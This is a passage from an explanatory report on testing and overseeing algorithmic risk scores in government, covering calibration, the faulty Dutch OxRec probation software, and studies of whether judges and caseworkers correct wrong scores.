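They measured this with expected calibration error, which sorts cases into bands by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the observed rate in each band, weighted by the number of cases. A low error can hide a serious problem when the outcome is rare. Suppose a model gives 980 people an average score of 7%, and 5% of them have the outcome. It gives another 20 people a score of 90%, and 40% of them have it. The expected calibration error is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 50, or only about 3 percentage points. But the agency will act on the 20 people, whose score is more than twice the observed rate.

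Newer models can do better under favourable conditions. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 estimated how often various AI agents succeeded at cybersecurity tasks. Their estimates had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points and correlated with the true rates at 0.91 or higher. However, the prompts included other agents' results on the same tasks, and average success rates are much easier to predict than whether a particular family will come to harm. The study suggests giving the model base rates and comparable past cases, then testing whether its percentages improve.

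*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) tested an early version of that idea by showing language models 50 defendants from the Florida data, with their outcomes, before asking about new ones. Mallari and colleagues later used the same data without examples. All three models they tested predicted reoffending for more than 47.6% of defendants, the share who did reoffend, and none was more accurate than ordinary people or COMPAS. Llama overpredicted even though it gave identical answers in all three runs of the basic test. Adding the COMPAS score or people's predictions to the prompt improved accuracy, in some cases beyond that of the human participants, but the researchers still considered it too low for practical use.

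The models in that experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the Florida records have been public for years, so a newer model may have been trained on them and their outcomes. A silent trial on live cases avoids this problem because the outcomes haven't happened yet. The agency can judge the results by the same measures it would use for any other score, provided it has chosen the right outcome.

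The agency can also train a language model on its own records. Zhang and Coston cite a study of housing placements which found that training a model on summaries of outreach workers' notes could improve both accuracy and fairness measures. This training ties the ratings to recorded decisions. But past placements show what officials decided rather than what people needed, so the problems of proxy outcomes and selective labels return.

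### Keeping the version that passed

Test results apply to one version of a model with one prompt and one set of settings. Suppliers often let customers request a model by a general name that points to the newest version, so the model can change while the agency's own software stays the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used the general name "jev-latest" and did not log which version answered in its main runs. A separate test the same day did record the version, and all 2,250 requests went to the same one. An agency that scores families for two years can't expect the version to stay the same. It should request an exact version where the supplier offers one, and store the version, prompt and settings with every score. If the supplier withdraws that version, the agency has to repeat the tests on the replacement before anyone relies on its ratings.

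## Is the software in use the model that was validated?

A fixed formula does not change when a supplier releases a new version, but someone still has to turn it into software, and a mistake at that stage can affect every score. Dutch probation officers began using the OxRec tool in 2018, and seven years later inspectors discovered that its software had never calculated a risk correctly. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published in February 2026 by the Dutch justice and security inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), describes the faults.

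### From 13 answers to a percentage

Three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders, for example on whether treatment or a location ban would reduce the risk of reoffending. Officers had to fill in OxRec for every advisory report, and in 2023 and 2024 they used it more than 43,500 times a year. They entered 13 characteristics: sex, age, time in detention, present and past convictions for violence, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

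Each answer has a weight, and the software adds up the weights. In the calculation for violent reoffending, being a woman takes 1.364 off the total and drug misuse adds 0.4117. OxRec is a Cox model, a common statistical method for outcomes that unfold over time. In its standard form, such a model turns the total into a risk as follows:

risk within two years = 1 − S^exp(total)

Here S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend within two years. If S is 0.80, a person with a total of zero has a 20% risk. Drug misuse, which has a weight of 0.571 for general reoffending (any offence), raises the risk to 33%.

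OxRec also sorts people into risk categories. For general reoffending, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and above 50% is high. For violence, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%. The software puts the percentages and categories straight into the officer's report, and a judge may then see them.

### Three faults and two missing characteristics

OxRec has separate formulas for people who have been in detention and people who have not. The inspectorate found three faults in the software, two of which concern this distinction.

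| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The two formulas were the wrong way round | Too low for people who had been in detention, too high for others |
| People held for less than six months counted as not detained | None, because the swap gave them the right formula after all |
| The weight for drug misuse in general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571 | Too low for people who misuse drugs |

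The wrong drug weight does little damage by itself, giving a risk of 31% instead of 33% in the example above. The swapped formulas did more damage and also hid the mistake about short detention. If a programmer had corrected only the swap, the software would have started using the wrong formula for people held for less than six months. The probation service repaired the swap in autumn 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's reply to the inspectorate. The ministry mentions a few other adjustments but doesn't say whether they included the rule about short detention.

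The original OxRec also used two characteristics that the Dutch version leaves out. The probation service removed migration background because using it would have meant treating people differently by ethnicity. Severe mental illness, such as psychosis, was left out because the Dutch test data did not include it. The service kept the original weights for the other characteristics. It gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one, and it treated everyone as free of severe mental illness. Officers could not enter a psychosis, so people with one got a score that was too low.

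### What the developers had tested

The University of Oxford developed OxRec in 2016 from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before adopting it, the Dutch service asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and the predicted risks were far too high. The developers scaled down everyone's predicted risk by the same factor so that the average matched the observed rate, but did not fit new weights to the Dutch data.

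The Dutch form also defines 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. The Swedish researchers classed people as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children, so they apply the Swedish weight for employment to some people the researchers would have classed as unemployed. The developers thought such differences might partly explain the lower AUC. The service also uses OxRec for suspects who have not been convicted, although the original data covered only prisoners.

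The AUC of 0.68 is for scores the developers calculated themselves. Officers never saw scores calculated that way, because the service's software contained the faults from the first day. Nobody has published an AUC for the scores officers saw.

### Where the 21% comes from

To estimate the effect of the errors, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each one twice, first as the probation software did and then with the correct formulas and weights, the Dutch calibration and the two missing characteristics.

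| Category from the software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The software gave the wrong category for general reoffending in about 21% of combinations, and the correct one was usually higher. It understated this risk in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. Where it overstated the risk, it did so by 6.2 points on average, and some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points. The errors for violence averaged about one point, because the two formulas differ less there.

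These are shares of combinations, not of people. The inspectorate describes no weighting, so a combination that officers almost never see apparently counts as much as one they see every day. If every combination counts once, half of them include severe mental illness. Suppose the category is wrong in 30% of those and 12% of the rest, or 21% overall. If only 5% of real clients have a severe mental illness, the category is wrong for about 13% of clients. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether the software more often understates or overstates real clients' risk. OxRec has four options for time in detention, three of them for six months or more, so the simulation probably includes many people with long detentions, whose risk the software understated. If most real clients have spent little or no time in detention, overstated risks could be more common among them than in the simulation.

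In this comparison, the inspectorate may also have counted some correct risk categories as too low. The developers scaled the Dutch risks so that their average matched the observed rate, but they did this while treating everyone as free of severe mental illness. Restoring that characteristic raises some scores and lowers none, so the average rises above the observed rate. The ministry attributes the 21% to the software faults alone, but the figure also includes the effect of the missing characteristics.

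Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), puts the share of recommendations with a wrong risk at about a quarter. The Dutch wording, reproduced in Security Management's *risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, is the same, so this is not a translation error. The press release does not explain the difference from 21%. It may count cases where the category for either general or violent reoffending was wrong. That share must be between 21% (if every wrong violence category coincides with a wrong general one) and 27% (if none does), and it would be 26% if the two kinds of error were unrelated. In the written exchange *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), an MP asked about "a quarter" of cases, and the state secretary for justice answered with 21% and 6%.

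### Effects on advice and sentences

The inspectorate did not examine how far the scores changed officers' advice, or how prosecutors and judges weighed that advice. Officers' final rating agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, but many might have reached the same rating without OxRec. They had also received training that compared their own judgement to a coin toss. Inspectors found 97 published rulings that mention an OxRec estimate, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings. A spokeswoman for the Council for the Judiciary said that judges consider much more than the probation advice, according to ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*.

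The ministry argues that nobody can establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, because human judgement can't be reconstructed. That is true of a single case, but the service has collected data since 2018 that the inspectorate thinks it could have used to refit the model. If those data include officers' answers, the service could recalculate past scores and replace the 21% with a count of real people. It could also compare the advice for people just above and just below the 50% line. If officers proposed much stricter conditions at 51% than at 49%, the category itself probably influenced them.

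In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary said the algorithm had not demonstrably led to anyone being punished too harshly. Neither the government nor the inspectorate had checked individual cases, however, so this answer offers little reassurance.

### The pause

The inspectorate told the probation boards about its first findings in July 2025. The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, about seven months later. At the usual rate, officers would have used it some 25,000 times in that time. Van Bruggen told Struijs that an earlier pause was not feasible, because so many officers needed new working arrangements.

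Officers still assess the risk of reoffending during the pause, using a structured questionnaire and checks by colleagues. The ministry wants the service to resume using OxRec after a full check of the software and the other improvements the inspectorate recommended. It expected to report progress to parliament in autumn 2026.

### Neighbourhood, income and privacy

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The probation service replied that its version did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister at the time said that the score reflected socio-economic status. Both replies could be true and the score could still be a proxy for ethnicity.

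The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. It accepts them only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The inspectorate found that the service had never compared OxRec with and without them. The service defended the neighbourhood score by arguing that it changes a person's risk by only 0 to 2 points on average, but such a small effect makes it hard to argue that the model needs the score. The inspectorate did not measure whether errors differed between ethnic groups, so it established a risk of discrimination but not its extent. In answers to Coenradie, Van Bruggen promised to remove characteristics only if the distinction they create is unjustified, and acknowledged that ignoring predictive factors can make the estimates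 less realistic.

The service had also never carried out a data protection impact assessment for OxRec or its three tools for sexual offences, although European privacy law requires one for profiling. It had assessed the advice process as a whole, but that assessment didn't mention algorithms. Such an assessment of OxRec might not have exposed the swapped formulas, but someone would have had to explain why the tool needed the neighbourhood score. The service has since commissioned an assessment for OxRec. It also disputes the inspectorate's view that OxRec is legally an AI system.

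### Recalibrating and refitting

Recalibration works well when only the base rate has changed. In the Netherlands, nearly half of former prisoners come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people after community service or probation supervision, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026). Suppose a tool gives a high score to 70% of people who reoffend and 30% of those who don't. An agency calibrates it on 1,000 former prisoners, of whom 500 reoffend, then uses it on 1,000 people who have completed community service.

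| | Former prisoners | After community service |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 340 |
| People scored 70% | 500 | 436 |
| Of these, share who reoffend | 70% | 55% |
| People scored 30% | 500 | 564 |
| Of these, share who reoffend | 30% | 18% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The tool ranks both groups equally well, but in the second group it predicts 474 reoffenders and only 340 reoffend.

Multiplying every score by 340 ÷ 474, as the Dutch recalibration did with its own factor, gives 50% and 22%. This corrects the average, but the high score is too low and the low score too high. Adjusting the odds (the chance of reoffending divided by the chance of not reoffending) works better here. Multiplying everyone's odds by 0.515 (340 ÷ 660) gives the correct 55% and 18%.

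Neither adjustment makes up for a missing characteristic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a severe mental illness and half of those 100 reoffend, compared with 30% of the other 900. A model that treats everyone as healthy predicts 30% for all of them. Recalibrating raises this to 32%, which is right on average but 18 points too low for the people who are ill. Refitting recovers some of the lost information from the remaining characteristics. If officers record milder mental health problems for 80 of the people who are ill and 100 of the others, a refitted model predicts 39% for those 180 people and about 30% for everyone else.

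If migration background is linked to recorded reoffending in the Dutch data, refitting the model without it may put more weight on neighbourhood and income, making them stronger proxies for migration background. The service therefore needs to test the refitted model for each group before using it, as Amsterdam did with nationality.

### Testing the software

OxRec's formulas and weights are public, so anyone can calculate its scores. A second programmer who works from the published study, without seeing the existing code, should get the same percentages as the software for the same answers. Testing the software on two invented people who differed only in whether they had been in detention could have revealed the swap in an afternoon.

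The test cases have to cover every answer and every route through the formula. Random cases can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of people, 100 random cases have a 37% chance of including none of those people. With a formula as small as OxRec's, the agency can test every combination, as the inspectors did.

Even a perfect match shows only that the two programs give the same results for the same answers. It would not reveal that officers count volunteering as a job. To find that out, someone has to fill in the form for a sample of real files using the original definitions, and compare their answers with the officers' answers.

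Version control, which keeps a history of every change to the code, helped the inspectorate date the faults to 2018. An agency that also records which version produced each score can find everyone affected by a fault. Agencies should rerun all the tests after every change, including repairs.

### Monitoring scores and outcomes

A change in the scores is often the earliest sign of trouble. OxRec's officers handled about 3,600 cases a month. If 20% of clients normally rate as high risk, the monthly figure would fall between about 18.7% and 21.3% in 19 months out of 20 if only chance affected it. A month at 26% means that the clients, the way officers fill in the form or the software has changed. This check would have missed OxRec's faults, because they were there from the start. An agency should also compare its first months of scores with those in the validation study.

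Comparing predictions with outcomes takes longer, though OxRec's one-year predictions can be checked sooner than its two-year ones. The agency should make the comparison separately for each main group. Suppose 1,000 former prisoners reoffend at a rate of 50% and 1,000 other clients at 34%, but the software predicts 34% for the former prisoners and 50% for the others. Its predicted total of 840 reoffenders matches the actual total, even though the prediction for each group is wrong by 16 percentage points.

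National statistics can show whether the base rate of reoffending is drifting. The Dutch research centre WODC measures reoffending every two years, with separate figures for people leaving detention and people finishing community service or supervision. The latest measurement covers 2012 to 2022, according to 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026), so it comes too late to give early warning.

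### Dates for retesting

The probation service did not validate OxRec again after 2018 and, at the time of the inspection, had no plans to test any of its risk tools regularly. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, it uses STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, which add up points. The inspectorate found no faults in their software, but researchers have tested only STATIC-99R on Dutch offenders. They used data from 1995 to 2002 and found an AUC of 0.74, but did not check calibration. The software also does not produce the combined score that the manuals prescribe, so officers have to combine the results of the three tools themselves. A "high" rating on STATIC-99R starts at a risk of 19.6%, compared with 50% for general reoffending on OxRec, and officers see no percentage that would alert them to the difference. The ministry saw no need to pause these tools.

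OxRec is used in enough cases to provide plenty of data for a new validation every two years. Some changes should prompt an earlier one, such as a new form, a different group of clients or the removal of a characteristic. The inspectorate recommends regular validation and refitting but sets no interval.

### When to stop using a score

An agency can decide in advance which findings will make it stop. The thresholds below are examples.

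| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The software and an independent calculation differ by more than rounding | Withhold the affected scores until a repaired version passes every test |
| Predicted and observed rates in a main group differ by more than 5 points, and chance can't explain it | Withhold the percentages for that group until analysts have recalibrated or refitted the model |
| The share of high scores jumps and nobody can explain it within a month | Stop issuing new scores |
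| The date for revalidation has passed | Stop, unless a named official approves a short extension in writing |

Halting a faulty tool can also cause harm. The inspectorate thought it logical to halt OxRec if the service could not repair it quickly, but acknowledged that it had not studied the consequences, which the service expected to be severe. Officers might make more mistakes without a score than with a faulty one. The faulty OxRec still gave the correct category for general reoffending in 79% of the simulated combinations. To judge whether halting a tool would lead to more mistakes, an agency needs to know how well its staff assess risk without the score. It also needs a replacement procedure that staff have already practised. Otherwise, preparing one will delay the pause, as it did in the Netherlands, where the service took months to prepare working arrangements.

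## Do human reviewers correct wrong scores, and what helps them?

Having an official make the final decision protects people from wrong scores only if the official can tell which scores are wrong. Agencies often cite this safeguard when critics object that a score may be wrong. Dutch probation officers worked with OxRec's faulty scores for seven years before inspectors discovered the faults.

According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

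### Laboratory experiments

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, paid 554 people online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each participant read 25 short profiles of real defendants and estimated each defendant's risk from 0% to 100%. A randomly chosen 304 participants also saw a score from a model that the researchers had built to resemble the tools used in American courts. The model had an AUC of 0.67.

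| | People without the score | People with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.244 | 0.214 | 0.193 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

Seeing the risk score improved people's predictions, but nearly two thirds of those who saw it would have done better by copying it. About 30% of defendants in the full data broke the terms of their release. If that rate held for the profiles in the experiment, predicting 30% for everyone would have given a Brier score of about 0.21, at least as good as the average for people who saw the risk score.

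More confident participants did slightly worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 defendants. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, participants' predictions shifted towards it 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for White ones. Participants also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22% for White defendants. Much of this came from reacting to previous arrests and convictions, which the model had already counted. A score that passes every test of equal treatment can therefore still lead to unequal decisions.

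The participants were not judges, and apart from race and gender they saw only the five facts that the model used, so they had very little information to correct it with. But the overall result is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

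Professionals are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience.

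People may follow advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, and the researchers suggest that the childcare-benefit scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

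A more recent experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had less encouraging results. EDPS reports that it involved 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

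### Judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Field studies involve real decisions, but it is harder to establish who was right. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. A formula turned the PSA's scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw in about half of the 1,891 cases. The published counts give these rates:

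| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge departed from the PSA | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Cash bail where the PSA advised it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the PSA advised against it | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge followed the PSA somewhat more often after seeing it, but required cash bail at almost the same rate overall.

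To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, because nobody knows what defendants on cash bail would have done without it. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and the judge sees a recommendation for only one group. The judge gives 750 defendants in each group a signature bond. Without the recommendation, 150 of these commit an offence and 600 do not. With it, 140 do and 610 do not. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released on a signature bond. With the recommendation, the judge has therefore imposed cash bail on ten fewer people who would not have offended and released ten fewer who did, making 20 fewer errors in all.

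In the real data, the judge's error rate did not change significantly for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect on decisions. It found suggestive signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky. Both analyses use interim data from one county.

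Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the PSA automatically would have produced more false positives than the judge did, and that replacing the judge with a language model would have led to worse decisions too. Some of the PSA's poor result may come from the strict cut-off in the county's formula rather than from poor ranking. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge required it for 25%, but only about 5% committed a new violent offence. If that share would have been similar without any cash bail, at least 31% of defendants would be false positives for violence under the PSA and at least 20% under the judge, however well either ranked them.

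A second trial, a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, may clarify this. *Triage Score* (2026) uses this trial, for which the researchers have all the information the judges had when they made their decisions. This makes it easier to estimate how the PSA would perform without a judge, because fewer facts unknown to the researchers can have influenced the decisions.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) analysed bail decisions in an American city. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, whom an average over all judges would have hidden, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

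### Child welfare workers

Some of the best evidence that staff can catch wrong scores comes from a software fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which for a time showed hotline workers in Pennsylvania some miscalculated scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Green argues against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), but he accepts that staff overrode many errors in this case.

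Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. The gap between Black and White children in the share of reports selected for investigation was 9% under the workers' decisions, but would have been 20% under the scores alone. A smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions, and the effect on accuracy was less clear.

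Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, made little use of the risk scores they were shown. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. The meetings took place before the pandemic, soon after the county introduced its tool. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score, which ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Teams with access discussed each report before looking at its score.

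The workers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and paid attention to very high or low ones, but found those in the middle useless. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score surprised them, they usually dismissed it because they thought it depended too much on old history, was too sensitive to one factor such as alcohol, or didn't reflect the family's circumstances. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision, and no significant relationship between scores and decisions overall.

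Some of this scepticism was reasonable. The tool did not use the new report, so an injury described by a teacher could not affect the score. Even at a score of 20, the predicted chance of removal was 35%, so about two in three such children would stay at home. But workers also wrongly assumed that the tool counted parents' criminal records. The transcripts record how teams reasoned but not what happened to the children, so we can't tell from them whether the teams were right to ignore the scores. The county has since updated the tool and moved the meetings online.

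### Why the results differ

Reviewers can improve on a score when they have relevant information that it lacks. Suppose a child's score is 20%, which means odds of 1 to 4. A caseworker learns something from a teacher that is four times as common among children who come to harm as among other children with the same score. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, so the risk is 50%. But if the information is an old report that the model has already counted, the risk is still 20%, and a caseworker who raises the estimate to 50% counts the same evidence twice. Green and Chen's participants mostly had information that the model had already counted, while hotline workers can also hear the caller, which may tell them something the model lacks.

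Some errors are easier to notice than others. A worker who can see a family's long history may well notice a surprisingly low score. But if a fault makes the software show 40% for people whose true risk is 45%, about 45 in every 100 will reoffend instead of 40, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. An officer could follow all 100 and still miss the fault, as happened with OxRec's smaller errors. Finding it requires testing the software or comparing scores with outcomes across thousands of cases.

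Most officials get even less feedback than that, although feedback clearly helped people in the repeat of the COMPAS experiment.

A recommendation can also change how risky it is for an official to disagree with it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that the recommendation makes leniency less risky for judges, who can point to it if the defendant later reoffends. In Colorado, one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision because of the score.

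More public pressure doesn't seem to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants offended or missed court about as often as before.

EDPS lists assumptions about human review that often turn out to be false, and gives an example of each. Four of them concern the organisation more than the reviewer's judgement:

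| Assumption | Case in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have authority | When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its outside advisory group had no power to change how it was applied |
| Reviewers can override in practice | Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides |
| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores for partner violence |
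| Reviewers have the right aims | Under Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), targets rewarded staff for issuing many debt notices, and many approved them without proper review |

EDPS chose these cases because something went wrong, so they show how review can fail but not how often it does.

### Changing what reviewers see

An agency can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms, and EDPS reports that some radiology departments encourage it. It keeps the first judgement independent of the score, but reviewers may then stick to that judgement, as most of the Colorado teams did. Recording it is still useful because the agency can see which decisions changed after reviewers saw the score. If reviewers switch 70 decisions in 1,000, and later evidence shows that 40 switches corrected a mistake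 and 30 created one, showing the score led to a net gain of ten correct decisions. The British benefits department goes further and never shows staff the risk rating for Universal Credit advances.

People often struggle to interpret uncertainty when it is shown to them. The Colorado screen displayed the predicted percentage for every score, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20. Sargeant and colleagues prefer a yellow flag as a warning, with training on what it means. They have not tested it on reviewers, and they note that neither the model nor the official has information about the future.

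A plausible explanation can also make a wrong score more convincing. In an experiment described by EDPS, wrong recommendations with simple explanations led 220 clinicians to choose worse treatments.

The agency could instead withhold weak predictions. This makes sense only if officials decide those cases better without the score, an assumption that Sargeant and colleagues think is often wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest using trial data to decide which kinds of case should come with a recommendation. They are stricter about letting the algorithm decide, and would have it replace the human only where it would do better even under the least favourable assumptions about unobserved outcomes. Both rules need a trial first, and a rule learned in one county may not suit another.

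Training can help if it includes examples of the system's mistakes. EDPS cites research in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias, although Green cites studies showing that training can't eliminate the bias.

A second reviewer can help too, preferably one who has not seen the first reviewer's conclusion. If two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong scores, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%. But if they read the same incomplete file, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the share missed by both could be close to 30%.

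### Checking the reviewers

EDPS describes software used in airport security that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught the threat. An agency could do the same by giving reviewers invented or closed files with deliberately wrong scores. It would have to make sure that no planted score affected a real person.

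It also takes many tests to measure how reliably a reviewer catches planted errors. If a reviewer catches four of five, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 28% to 99%. If they catch 40 of 50, it narrows to between 66% and 90%. Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that someone thought of, and the EDPS gives no figures on how well the method would work for risk scores.

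Override rates are easier to collect but hard to interpret. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Officers may have accepted the scores without thinking, or examined every case and usually agreed. A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers correct wrong scores, either. The judge in Dane County departed from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk tool, in a quarter of cases after seeing it, with no measurable gain.

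To learn whether overrides help, an agency has to follow up the cases that reviewers changed. In the city with 10,000 buildings, 24% of the 500 flagged buildings have a serious hazard. Suppose two reviewers each remove 50 buildings from that list. If they had chosen at random, each would have removed about 12 hazardous buildings. The city inspects the removed buildings anyway and finds serious hazards in two of the buildings the first reviewer removed and 13 of those the second removed. Both reviewers have the same override rate, so that rate alone can't show that the first has useful information while the second is doing no better than chance.

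It is harder to check whether an override was right when it leads to detention, because the agency can't see what the person would have done if released. The agency should also compare overrides between groups, since reviewers may raise the assessed risk for some groups and lower it for others.

Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't find the hazards that the ranking missed. In the city, 180 hazards lie among the 9,500 unflagged buildings. If staff read a random tenth of those files, they will come across about 18 hazardous buildings, and if they recognise half of them, they will find nine. At ten minutes per file, this takes almost 160 hours. EDPS warns that people outside the sample get no protection from it, and that checks made after a decision may come too late. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. (Estimating how many hazards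 the ranking misses still requires some purely random inspections.)

### Minutes per case

All of this takes time, and time pressure can make automation bias worse, according to aviation research that EDPS cites. Eiermann and colleagues timed real reviews and found that the Colorado teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, including 3.06 minutes reading the family's history and 4.51 minutes reading the new report. The shortest review took one minute and the longest took 40.

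Suppose a hotline receives 120 reports a day and has four caseworkers, each with six hours for reviews. That gives 1,440 staff minutes.

| Arrangement | Time per report |
|---|---|
| All four discuss every report | 3 minutes |
| One caseworker reviews each report | 12 minutes |
| All four discuss 20 reports, and one caseworker reviews each of the other 100 | 12 minutes for the 20, 4.8 minutes for the rest |

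If all four caseworkers discuss every report, they run out of time before they finish reading the family's history. If one caseworker handles each report, they have time to think about it but not to discuss it. In the mixed arrangement, a caseworker working alone has time to read the new report but not the history. A 12-minute team discussion of every report would take 5,760 staff minutes a day, which would require 16 caseworkers.

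If the agency can't afford 16, it has to choose which reports get a proper review. If it chooses by score, a dangerous case with a wrongly low score would get less than five minutes. Reserving some team discussions for reports chosen at random, or for reports a caseworker finds worrying, reduces this risk. An agency should also leave some of its reviewers' time unscheduled, because a single 40-minute case in the table's first arrangement would use up the time for 13 others.

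### Green's case for institutional approval

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely. He searched for relevant documents and did not draw a random sample, so the counts describe his collection and not the world's laws. (What the law now means by human involvement is a separate question.)

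He objects that these policies assume an ability most people don't have. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were.

Green argues that human review then does harm by giving false assurance. An agency can praise the algorithm for being more accurate than people and, when critics point out its errors, reply that people are in charge. Frontline staff also take the blame for those errors. After facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing but upheld one sentence because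 it would have been the same without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score that may not change any sentence has no purpose.

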